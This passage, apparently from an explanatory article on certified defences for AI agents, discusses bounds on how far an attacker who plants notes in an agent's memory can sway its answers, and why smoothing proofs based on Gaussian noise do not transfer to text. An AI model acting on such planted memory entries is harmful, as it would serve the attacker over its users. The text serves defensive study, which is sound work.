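The limit rises to 40% if an attacker plants two notes and 68% if they plant three. It applies only to a single answer, so an agent that consults its memory at each of 20 steps would need a guarantee that covers all 20 together.

The proof for policy smoothing does not transfer directly to text, because nobody can add Gaussian noise to words. Randomly deleting or replacing words is the natural substitute, but Regehr and colleagues' result on privacy budgets suggests that an adaptive attacker could then do more damage than a bound for fixed perturbations allows.
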